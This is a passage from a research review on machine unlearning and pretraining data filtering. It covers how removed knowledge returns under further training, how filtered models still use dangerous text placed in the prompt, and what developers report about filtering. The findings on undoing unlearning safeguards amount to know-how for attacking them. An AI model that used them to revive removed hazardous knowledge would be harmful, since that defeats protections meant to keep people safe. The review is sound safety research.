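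2. The prerequisites survived. Unlearning deleted the knowledge, but the model kept what it needs to learn it again cheaply.
3. The further training reversed a shallow change. Unlearning moved the weights slightly, and the training moved them back.

They lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | After training without the answers | Compared with a model that never had the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
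| Hidden knowledge | The knowledge can return | The unlearned model regains much more |
| Surviving prerequisites | The knowledge stays lost, unless the model can infer it | Both models gain about the same |
| Reversal | The knowledge returns as the weights move back | The unlearned model regains much more |

Hidden knowledge and reversal can both be true, because the knowledge could have stayed hidden in the model until retraining reversed the unlearning. Surviving prerequisites can't explain Deeb and Roger's main result, because a model can't work out the year of a particular event just from understanding dates. Prerequisites can explain fast relearning only if the retraining supplies the answers or lets the model work them out.

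### Giving a reference model the same training

A reference model is trained from the start without the forget domain. If researchers give it the same further training as the unlearned model, its progress shows how quickly a model can learn the domain from the prerequisites alone.

In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), Chen, Hsieh and colleagues made this comparison using facts about invented authors. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the forgotten material they could extract from a Llama model with a billion weights.

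| Model | Before further training | After training on other facts | After training on the forgotten facts | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| RMU | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

The last column is the most informative because that training included the answers. The reference model could read English and knew about many other invented authors, so it presumably had all the prerequisites. Yet its score rose by less than 0.01, compared with 0.64 for the model unlearned with RMU. Prerequisites would therefore account for only 1% to 3% of the three unlearned models' recovery. When the training covered only the forgotten facts, the unlearned models regained less, and the reference model's small gain was 5% to 25% of theirs.

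Two other studies of invented authors support this result. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned by standard methods quickly relearned the forgotten facts when trained on them again. The paper's own method slowed relearning, but the reference model learned the facts even more slowly. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that contained none of the forgotten names. The unlearned models began to give the names again, while the reference model never gave one.

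Invented facts are an easy case, however, since knowing one author's name doesn't help a model learn another's. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on skills instead. In one experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. In another, they tried to remove Korean while keeping English.

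They trained the full model to copy the outputs of a reference model until the two behaved almost identically, instead of using an ordinary unlearning method. Judged by behaviour alone, this is about the best result unlearning could achieve. They then trained both models on the forgotten skill, and the copy relearned it much faster. Both models could add and subtract equally well, so the copy's surviving ability to add can't explain the difference.

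Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same reference model. This copy learned the forgotten skill about as slowly as the reference model did. Both copies had the same teacher and behaved nearly the same way, so the faster relearning most likely comes from something left in the weights of the copy that once had the skill.

The same approach works without a perfect reference model. When the researchers unlearned a skill by standard methods and then trained a fresh network to copy the result, the new network relearned the skill much more slowly than the network it copied. Copying slowed relearning less when the original unlearning had worked badly, as with RMU, which left the arithmetic model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction.

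### When the reference model learns quickly too

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reports a case in which prerequisites explain nearly all of the recovery. The researchers removed one digit from networks that recognise handwritten digits, then retrained only the last layer on examples of all the digits. Networks unlearned by three standard methods reached 97% to 99% accuracy on the forgotten digit, but a network that had never seen that digit before this step reached 95%. Digits share similar strokes and loops, so a network that has learned nine of them probably has most of what it needs to recognise the tenth. Without this comparison, 97% accuracy would have looked like proof that the unlearned networks still held hidden knowledge of the digit.

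Another test distinguished the unlearned networks from the reference network more clearly. The researchers looked for a simple conversion from each network's internal activity to that of the original. With this conversion, the unlearned networks recognised the forgotten digit 84% to 97% of the time, compared with 59% for the reference network. The unlearned networks therefore seem to have kept some information about the digit, although it was barely detectable from their accuracy after refitting.

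Reference models can also recover facts by inference. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studied knowledge graphs, which store facts in the form "Camila, husband, Xavier". An embedding model gives each person and each relation a list of numbers. In one common version, a fact counts as plausible if the numbers for "Camila" plus those for "husband" roughly equal the numbers for "Xavier".

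When Fazel and colleagues trained these models on facts that did not include the deleted ones, even the reference model began to rank some deleted facts higher, because the remaining facts made them likely. They therefore counted only the excess as a failure to forget:

leakage = (rise in the unlearned model's score) − (rise in the reference model's score)

where a higher score means that the model ranks the deleted facts higher. They divided this by the amount of knowledge that retraining from scratch would have erased. With the further training that caused the most leakage, the result for two existing unlearning methods ranged from 31% to 234%. (It can exceed 100% because a method can push the deleted facts below their rank in the reference model.) The researchers' own method brought it down to between 10% and 72%.

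These models are much simpler than language models, but language models can also infer one fact from others. A test that assumes every returning fact was still hidden in the model would therefore overstate how much knowledge unlearning left behind.

### Shared topic or similar sentences?

If the knowledge is still in the weights, why does training on other text bring it out? Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of different kinds of text in a benchmark called BLUR. They took models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and trained them on three kinds of text: passages about Harry, text about wizards and magic in general, and meaningless filler. None of it contained the answers to the test questions. The table shows how closely a model's answers matched those it gave before unlearning.

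| Unlearning method | No further training | Passages about Harry | Wizards and magic | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

More closely related text generally restored more, as one would expect if the model relearned a topic from its prerequisites. But Hu and colleagues didn't give a reference model the same training. Their score also measures shared wording, so passages about Harry might raise it just by making the model use more of the books' words. Filler text, which can't have taught the model anything about the subjects tested, raised the score in six of the nine combinations of method and subject.

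Yoon and colleagues also found that the collections of text differed in size, so the models received more training on some than on others. When they equalized the amount of training and counted each model's best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even the filler text did about as well as the rest.

They suggest that similar sentences matter more than a shared topic. In their own experiment, the models had to forget the full names of some invented authors. They compared two kinds of further training:

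- other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born
- questions about the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the forgotten questions

The similarly worded questions shared no authors with the forgotten set, but with all three unlearning methods they brought back more of the forgotten names than the other facts did. After a certain amount of gradient ascent, the other facts brought back none.

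Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking separately at the names in the answers and the wording the answers shared. Nearly every answer contained a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a different name. Unlearning increased the loss on the shared phrase more than on the names, so the model became less likely to begin the answer, while the name itself stayed relatively accessible. Training on answers about other authors restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name again.

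The researchers tested this explanation by rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning. The loss then rose about equally on both parts of the answer, and after enough unlearning the names no longer came back. This is strong evidence for hidden knowledge here, but the invented authors were an unusually favourable case because the questions about them were so alike. In BLUR, the three collections of text, one about Harry Potter, one about magic and one about nothing, hardly differed in how closely their sentences resembled the test questions, so the benchmark can't show how much sentence form matters in more varied text.

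### Moving the weights back

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked directly for reversal. They used two-layer networks small enough that they could read the learned rules from the weights. Each network's task was to determine whether at least one of several clauses was true. For example, a clause might require that inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all be on. The researchers erased one clause and then trained the network only on the others.

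| How the researchers erased the clause | Runs in which it came back |
|---|---|
| Task vector | 83% |
| Gradient ascent | 46% |
| Training a new network to copy the old one on the other clauses | 0% |

In the first two rows, erasure barely changed the pattern of weights that represented the clause. The new network had an unrelated pattern, and the clause never came back unless the researchers trained it on the clause alone.

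Kodama and colleagues then tested whether the weights had drifted at random or reversed their earlier movement. They measured the fraction of the later movement that lay along the same line as the change made during erasure. For a clause with four inputs, random movement would give about 0.42 on average, but the measured averages were between 0.91 and 1. The measure doesn't show which way the weights moved along that line, but the return of the clause suggests that they moved back. Clauses they had not tried to erase showed the same pattern, so the training seems to have undone the whole change.

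The knowledge graphs show why unrelated facts can have this effect. Suppose unlearning makes the model forget Camila's child by shifting Camila's numbers. The fact about her husband then fits less well too, because it uses the same numbers. Training the model on that fact again shifts the numbers back, which also restores the fact about her child. Fazel and colleagues traced most of the relearning to numbers shared by the deleted facts and the facts in the later training, so entanglement makes unlearning less permanent as well as more damaging.

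So a change should last longer if it affects only weights that other knowledge rarely uses. Yi Chen and colleagues tested this in language models by measuring how far unlearning had moved the weights in total and how much it had concentrated on weights that mattered more for the forgotten facts than for the kept ones. Concentration had a correlation of −0.78 with the amount of relearning, compared with −0.36 for total distance (−1 would mean that a higher value perfectly predicted less relearning).

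They also built a method that sets such weights to zero. In the billion-weight model, the extraction score rose only from 0.10 to 0.20 after training on both the other facts and the forgotten ones. But this version of the method also lowered the model's general performance score to 0.49, compared with 0.60 for the reference model, so it did not entirely avoid entanglement.

### The order of earlier training

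The effect of unlearning also depends on when a model learned the material. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets but varied when the models saw the dataset to be unlearned, a set of polite refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot assist you". They tested five models with 1 to 14 billion weights and three unlearning methods. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, models unlearned the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last.

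In another experiment, Jiatong Yu and colleagues trained a model on two wordings of the same kind of answer, then made it unlearn one of them. Unlearning reduced both wordings in two of the six training orders and only the targeted wording in the other four. They did not test relearning, but if training order affects how deeply a model forgets, it may well affect how easily the knowledge returns.

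They also proved a result for a simple linear model that learns two datasets in either order. If both versions then undergo the same gradient ascent, the average squared difference between their predictions is eventually at least

*C*(1 + ρ)^(2*t*)

after *t* steps, where *C* and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the training. With ρ = 0.1, this lower bound grows almost 14,000-fold in 50 steps. The two versions therefore can't both end up matching one reference model. The proof covers only unlearning that uses nothing but the forget data, and many methods also train on material to keep.

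The reference model is therefore a less definite standard than it first appears. It should have the same training history as the unlearned model apart from the missing material, because otherwise a difference in relearning may come from the order of training. The many experiments that unlearn freshly taught facts should also be interpreted with caution. Deeb and Roger found that facts from fine-tuning were harder to bring back than facts from pretraining, so tests that use facts about invented authors may make unlearning look more permanent than it would be for knowledge a developer wants to remove.

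### How much do prerequisites explain?

Fast relearning alone is poor evidence about prerequisites, because it combines two savings. Let *n*ᵤ be the training that an unlearned model needs to regain a skill. As before, *n₁* and *n₀* are the training needed to learn it for the first time with and without the prerequisites. Then:

- *n₀* − *n₁* is the saving from prerequisites
- *n₁* − *n*ᵤ is the saving from what unlearning left behind

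Suppose a model without the prerequisites needs 10,000 examples to learn a skill, a reference model that knows the prerequisites but never learned the skill needs 2,000, and a model that has unlearned the skill needs 50. An observer who saw only the unlearned model might conclude that the skill was easy to learn from its prerequisites, when it really takes 2,000 examples. Comparing the unlearned model with the reference model corrects this mistake, but measuring how much the prerequisites help also requires the model without them. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, that model would know no addition or subtraction. They compared only models that could add and subtract, so the experiment shows that unlearning left something behind but not how much addition helps a model learn multiplication.

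Models relearn arbitrary facts almost entirely from what remains of the old knowledge, whereas the network relearned the handwritten digit almost entirely from what it had learned about other digits. Most skills probably lie somewhere in between, but few experiments have measured where.

A perfect unlearning method would raise *n*ᵤ to *n₁*, and raising it further would mean removing some of the prerequisites too. Perfect unlearning would therefore give strong protection against relearning the invented authors, whose details the reference model hardly learned even when trained on them, but almost none against relearning the digit.

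## Does leaving data out keep dangerous knowledge out?

Leaving dangerous material out of the training text can keep a model largely ignorant of it, and no prompt can bring out facts the model never learned. But the model still has the general knowledge that the missing material builds on, so it can learn the material in further training or use it when someone puts it in the prompt.

A perfectly filtered model is like the reference models in the relearning experiments. Giving it the missing knowledge takes the full amount of training needed to teach it, *n₁*, instead of the much smaller amount needed to revive it, *n*ᵤ. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that a model without dangerous knowledge is unlikely to help an attacker even if they have completely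 disabled its safety training.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in a paper also called *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They targeted the kind of biology covered by a public test that experts wrote as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Its questions are relevant to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

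The filter had two steps:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in, and more than 90% of documents passed.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which to remove.

The strictest version removed every document the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that contained more scientific text. Another version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Running both the word search and the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

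A model can do well on the public test without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, where models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology.

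The researchers then trained the models further on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed topic. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods applied to finished models. One of those methods is circuit breaking, which works much like RMU.

Training the models on unrelated text showed whether their dangerous knowledge was hidden or missing. When O'Brien and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection that circuit breaking had provided quickly wore off, but the filtered models' scores on the biology test didn't change.

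In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not much, and the researchers admit that anyone who can train a model could train it for longer. They think finding good text would be harder. The harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its creators more than $200,000. The models were also weak by present standards, since even the unfiltered one barely reached 50% on the full public test. The experiment therefore can't show how well filtering would work in a much more capable model.

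Filtering seems to be better at keeping out knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, whereas specialised scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents and is hard to reproduce without them.

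### When the answer is in the prompt

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a question about each. When given the abstract along with the question, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed particular facts but not the ability to read a scientific abstract, which was all this test required.

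Unlike filtered models, models treated with circuit breaking often failed these questions even when the supplied text contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no defence or combination of defences held up against both further training and supplied text.

It is hard to say how much this weakness matters. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can look up an answer, but not that it can do anything difficult with that answer. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can find the text to give the model can read it themselves. That is less reassuring if the text is long or technical and the reader needs it explained.

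A company that keeps its model's weights private could make use of the same weakness. It could connect the model to a database of the missing material for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and give everyone else the model without the database.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Dangerous knowledge is usually close to useful knowledge, so a filter has to separate neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford chose to remove medicine and keep biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and the filtered models could only guess on medical exams.

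They also compared filtering out whole documents with filtering out single tokens. The difference matters because medical content is widely scattered. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in documents the classifier labelled medical, only half of the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore misses many medical passages and throws away a lot of other text. In its stronger form, the token filter replaced each medical token with a placeholder and never trained the model to predict the placeholder.

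To express the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how little training an unfiltered model would need to be equally bad at predicting medical text:

slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text)

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. After token filtering, the model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The slowdown was smaller in smaller models because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones as size increased.

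The differences in loss are smaller than these ratios suggest, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. If loss were proportional to compute^−0.05, for example, a 30-fold slowdown would mean 19% higher loss, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean 56% higher loss.

Still, the models' answers show that they had lost a lot. When Rathi and Radford asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with the stronger token filter replied that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat", using the everyday meaning of "cold". Scores fell slightly on biology questions and not noticeably on other subjects.

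A model that knows nothing about a subject might also fail to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with the stronger token filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the others. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether a familiar subject is dangerous.

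Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A developer therefore can't get the same protection by filtering only the data used in the last stage of training.

### Training against medicine

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also used some of it to make medicine harder for the model to learn later. They removed the documents that a classifier rated most medical, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step to raise the model's loss on the most medical of these documents. Doing this throughout pretraining added about 2% to the computation.

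They then trained each model on medical research papers until it could predict them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results for models with about a billion weights. The last three columns show how far each model's loss on the correct answers to test questions was above the unfiltered model's before any further training.

| Method | Further training needed | Medical questions | Biology questions | General questions |
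|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million tokens | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Suppression during pretraining raised the further training needed to about 20 times the amount needed with document filtering alone. This multiple was about 3 in the smallest models (113 million weights) and grew with model size. Every method reduced knowledge of biology more than general knowledge. But suppression damaged biology less than token filtering or RMU did at this size, while giving much more protection.

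This result complicates the idea that *n₁* is the most that removing knowledge can achieve. The suppressed model was harder to teach than a model that had never read the documents. Suppression may have damaged some of the prerequisites for medicine, and the extra loss on biology fits that explanation. Suppression may also have left the weights in a state that makes medicine slow to learn, even with the prerequisites intact. Glarou and Jaggi leave the cause to future work.

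Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Each combination of method and size also had only one pretrained model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### Did the filtered model really relearn medicine?

The first row of that table seems to contradict the earlier results. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models held out against 305 million tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi's caught up after 0.1 million, which is roughly the length of one novel. But the three studies measured different things:

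| Study | What the researchers measured | Result for filtering |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Accuracy on biology questions after further training | Resistance up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Compute at which an unfiltered model predicts medical text equally badly | 30 times less (documents), 7,000 times less (tokens) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Further training needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model | 0.1 million tokens (documents) |

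A model can get better at predicting medical papers without learning much medicine. The papers share a vocabulary, a layout and many stock phrases, such as "patients were randomly assigned". Someone who read a few dozen of them would get good at guessing the next word but would still fail a medical exam. The filtered model with a billion weights also had only a small gap to close, because its loss on medical papers was just 0.21 above the unfiltered model's.

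When each model caught up, Glarou and Jaggi checked what had happened to its medical knowledge. The table shows the extra loss on medical questions for models with 521 million weights, the largest for which they reported this comparison.

| Method | Before further training | After catching up on medical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
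| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The filtered model had caught up at predicting medical papers, but its loss on medical questions was slightly higher than before. It had learned to predict the papers without regaining the knowledge the questions test. This explains most of the apparent conflict, although the studies also used different subjects, filters and model sizes. Glarou and Jaggi's longest test of further training used 16 million tokens, so it can't show what 300 million would have done.

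In the same table, the suppressed model's loss on medical questions before further training was 3.96 higher than that of the model with filtering alone. By the time the suppressed model had caught up on medical papers, the difference was 0.78, so about four-fifths of suppression's additional effect had gone. With more training, suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone, but no worse than models with token filtering. The figure of 20 therefore measures how slowly a model learns to predict medical papers, and the lasting effect on medical knowledge seems to be smaller.

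The figure of 7,000 doesn't measure relearning either. When Rathi and Radford trained their largest models further on medical text, the model with token filtering needed about 13 times as much text to relearn as a model unlearned with RMU, and the one with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much. Undoing token filtering therefore took about nine times as much text as undoing document filtering, while the two methods' slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200.

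Larger models also needed less further training, as a share of their pretraining, to catch up. So as models grow, filtering becomes more effective at keeping knowledge out, but not at making that knowledge harder to add later. Larger models tend to learn faster from the same text, and filtering doesn't change that.

### Narrow and broad filters

A narrow filter removes text about the dangerous subject but leaves in the related science. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of dangerous knowledge where guessing scores 25%, filtering lowered the model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. This removed a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code, mathematics, chemistry or biology. Even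 without filtering, the model knew little of the dangerous material, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a narrow filter would reduce the knowledge of a model that would otherwise know a lot.

When Yanda Chen and colleagues made the filter stricter, performance in chemistry and biology fell most. They also found that a classifier's test score poorly predicted how well it worked as a filter. The classifier that was most accurate on artificial documents needed too much compute to run on the whole collection, so they used it to double-check what a less demanding one had flagged. Using the two together did not reduce dangerous knowledge at all, perhaps because real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

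A filter broad enough to catch nearly every document on a topic also removes many unrelated ones. Glarou and Jaggi's filter caught 99% of medical documents in a test, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. A setting that balanced missed medical documents against wrongly removed ones would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training text. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter setting could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it lowered the model's performance on everything else.

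Better labels would reduce these errors, but developers would still have to decide which topics count as medicine. Rathi and Radford counted human physiology, immunology and virology as medicine and removed them. They kept public health, psychology and non-medical genetics. Another developer could reasonably choose differently, and the model would then learn different prerequisites for medicine.

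Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument" partly because it selects text by topic. Their classifier wasn't designed to find text that makes a model better at medicine without containing any medical knowledge, such as text that teaches the prerequisites for medicine. A filter that removed all such text would have to remove much of chemistry and biology, and probably some statistics.

In return, a broad filter should increase the amount of training a model needs to learn the missing knowledge. If that amount is *n₁* after a narrow filter, removing the prerequisites too would push it towards *n₀*. The benefit depends on the difference between the two, which none of these studies measured. Researchers could measure it by training one model without medicine and another without medicine or biology, then comparing how much more training each needs to pass a medical exam. If the second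 needed only slightly more than the first, removing biology would have added almost no protection.

The damage a method does to biology is a poor guide to how well it protects. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-weight models, RMU damaged biology the most and gave little protection, while suppression did much less damage and gave far more protection.

Some researchers want to avoid the choice by leaving the text in. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a marker in front of dangerous sentences during training, so that the model keeps the surrounding science and can still learn what to refuse. Selective gradient masking and removable modules also let the model read the text but confine what it learns. Yanda Chen and colleagues object to methods that only label text, because the model still acquires the harmful knowledge, which a clever prompt may bring out.

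### What developers report

Several large developers say they filter dangerous material out of their training text, but they give few details. OpenAI's clearest account concerns gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI reused filters from the earlier GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biology. It also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. This cut was broader than the filtering, since halving a dataset removes ordinary biology along with anything dangerous.

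O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several developers had published by 2025 and found no precise account of what the developers filtered, how much they removed or how they checked the results. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) and attributed this to competition and fear of copyright claims. Publishing a filter's details might also help people get around it, but developers could report how much it removed without that risk.

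The reports from 2026 describe safeguards around the model in much more detail than filtering. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, published with the model of that name, says only that the company's data filtering included "deduplication and classification". Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Any dangerous knowledge in Mythos 5 is therefore also in Fable 5, and the safeguards have to stop users from reaching it.

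Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that a later version, Mythos 5.1, could give people with basic technical training meaningful help with known chemical or biological weapons. Whatever Anthropic had filtered out, the model did not lack dangerous knowledge the way O'Brien and colleagues' models did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise treats all three models in that family as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI relies on safeguards to reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions changing the pretraining data to improve the model's alignment, but to control dangerous science it describes making the model refuse a wider range of topics for users flagged as high-risk.

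Safeguards on a finished model can be too broad as well. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because malicious requests can look like ordinary research. This was a serious drawback for legitimate users, but Anthropic could relax the block later without retraining the model. A filter on the training text is much harder to undo. Anthropic's post on removable modules notes that filtering produces a single model with fixed abilities, so making a second version for a vetted laboratory would require another expensive training run. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They think a developer could train a filtered model for the public and then teach a copy the missing material for trusted users, at a cost that is reasonable for the developer but high for an attacker.

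Filtering is more common in models built specifically for biology, where *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it the "safeguard of choice". The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, and ESM3-open, a protein model, left out data about certain viruses. How well filtering holds up against further training was still an open question when work on the paper began.

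In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat data filtering as a complete solution for open-weight language models. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but fail as models become more capable, because developers would also have to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous information in its prompt.

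## Can a model work out what was left out?

A model can sometimes work out a missing fact from hints scattered through its training text, if it already has the concepts needed to express the fact. There is much less evidence that a model can work out a missing concept. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that says Paris is the capital of France. The model still knows what a capital is, so it may infer the fact from pages about French ministries and embassies. But a model trained only on text from before 1931 has no concept of a website, and it would have to form one before it could learn any fact about websites.

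Both cases matter for data filtering. A filter can remove text that states a dangerous fact, but it can't easily remove everything that hints at one. In the invented families, a user could deduce a deleted fact from two others by a fixed rule. A model trained on ordinary text would more often have to combine many weak hints.

### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could work out a fact left out of their training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements, for example that "City 50337" is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements included that fact.

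In principle, a few distances are enough to locate the city. One distance places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second, from another known city, narrows this to at most two points, where the circles cross, and a third usually determines which is correct. But the model saw each distance in a separate training example. The researchers also added random errors to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single example would reveal the answer.

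The researchers trained ten models on about 5,000 examples per model for each of five disguised cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos). They then asked the models to name each city, with no distances in the prompt and no room to write out reasoning. The models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

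The models had never been trained to answer such questions, so they must have combined the distances themselves. They seem to have done this during fine-tuning, because GPT-3.5 failed when given up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt instead.

So a model doesn't need to read a fact to learn it. But GPT-3.5 already had every concept the task required. It had learned about Paris, distances and roughly where the world's cities are, and it only had to connect a new label to a place it had already learned about.

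### Where the ability failed

The other four tasks were more abstract. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What the model trained on | What it had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a named function, such as 19 and 6 | The rule, such as "divide by 3 and round down" | Defined most of the simple functions but struggled with rules that both multiply and add |
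| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but a lean towards the right answer |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two functions, without names | Which two functions | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden bits are odd or even | The value of each bit | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin task shows how many examples a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. No model was very accurate, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave 80% a higher probability. The researchers could tell from these probabilities alone which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

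GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models, though they may have differed in more than size. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences about anything dangerous, because the hidden facts would be more complex. They had also built special datasets in which every example was relevant, while real training text contains many documents that have nothing to do with the missing fact. But they noted that real text is also more varied, which might help.

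### Two invented people

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found almost no ability of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights on the birth years of invented people with names like "ReverentDawn". Some of the training facts gave a person's birth year, and others were about whether two people were born in the same year. The model learned more than 90% of these facts. The researchers then asked it about facts that followed from the ones it was trained on.

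| What the model had to infer | Guessing | After training on the facts | With the facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people share a birth year, from the year of each | 50% | 50.8% | 100% |
| A person's birth year, from someone born in the same year | 5% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Whether two people share a birth year, from a third person born in the same year as both | 50% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

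Four other models with 7 to 13 billion weights did about as badly. Putting the two necessary facts next to each other in the training text made almost no difference, and ten thousand worked examples of the inference helped only slightly. Training the model to first write down the facts it had learned and then answer raised accuracy on the first task to 93.5%, but accuracy on the other two stayed near chance. Those two required the model to recall who shared a birth year with whom, which it never did correctly. Peng Hu and colleagues connect this failure to the reversal curse.

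The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. GPT-3.5 had to link an invented label to a famous city, with about 5,000 clues for each city. Llama 2 had to link one invented person to another, using one or two facts. The earlier experiments on two-step questions found the same difference between joining an invented fact to a real one and joining two invented facts. GPT-3.5 was probably also the stronger model.

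Llama 2's failure also says nothing about missing prerequisites, because it could make the inference when the facts were in the prompt.

These models are all long out of date. Newer ones, such as Gemini 3 Pro, are much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. They can also reason at length before they answer, which should help when a model can recall the relevant facts but doesn't do so unprompted. So a current model can probably recover more missing facts than the 2024 figures suggest. But combining two facts to answer a question is easier than noticing, during training, that thousands of scattered sentences imply a missing fact.

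### French from scraps

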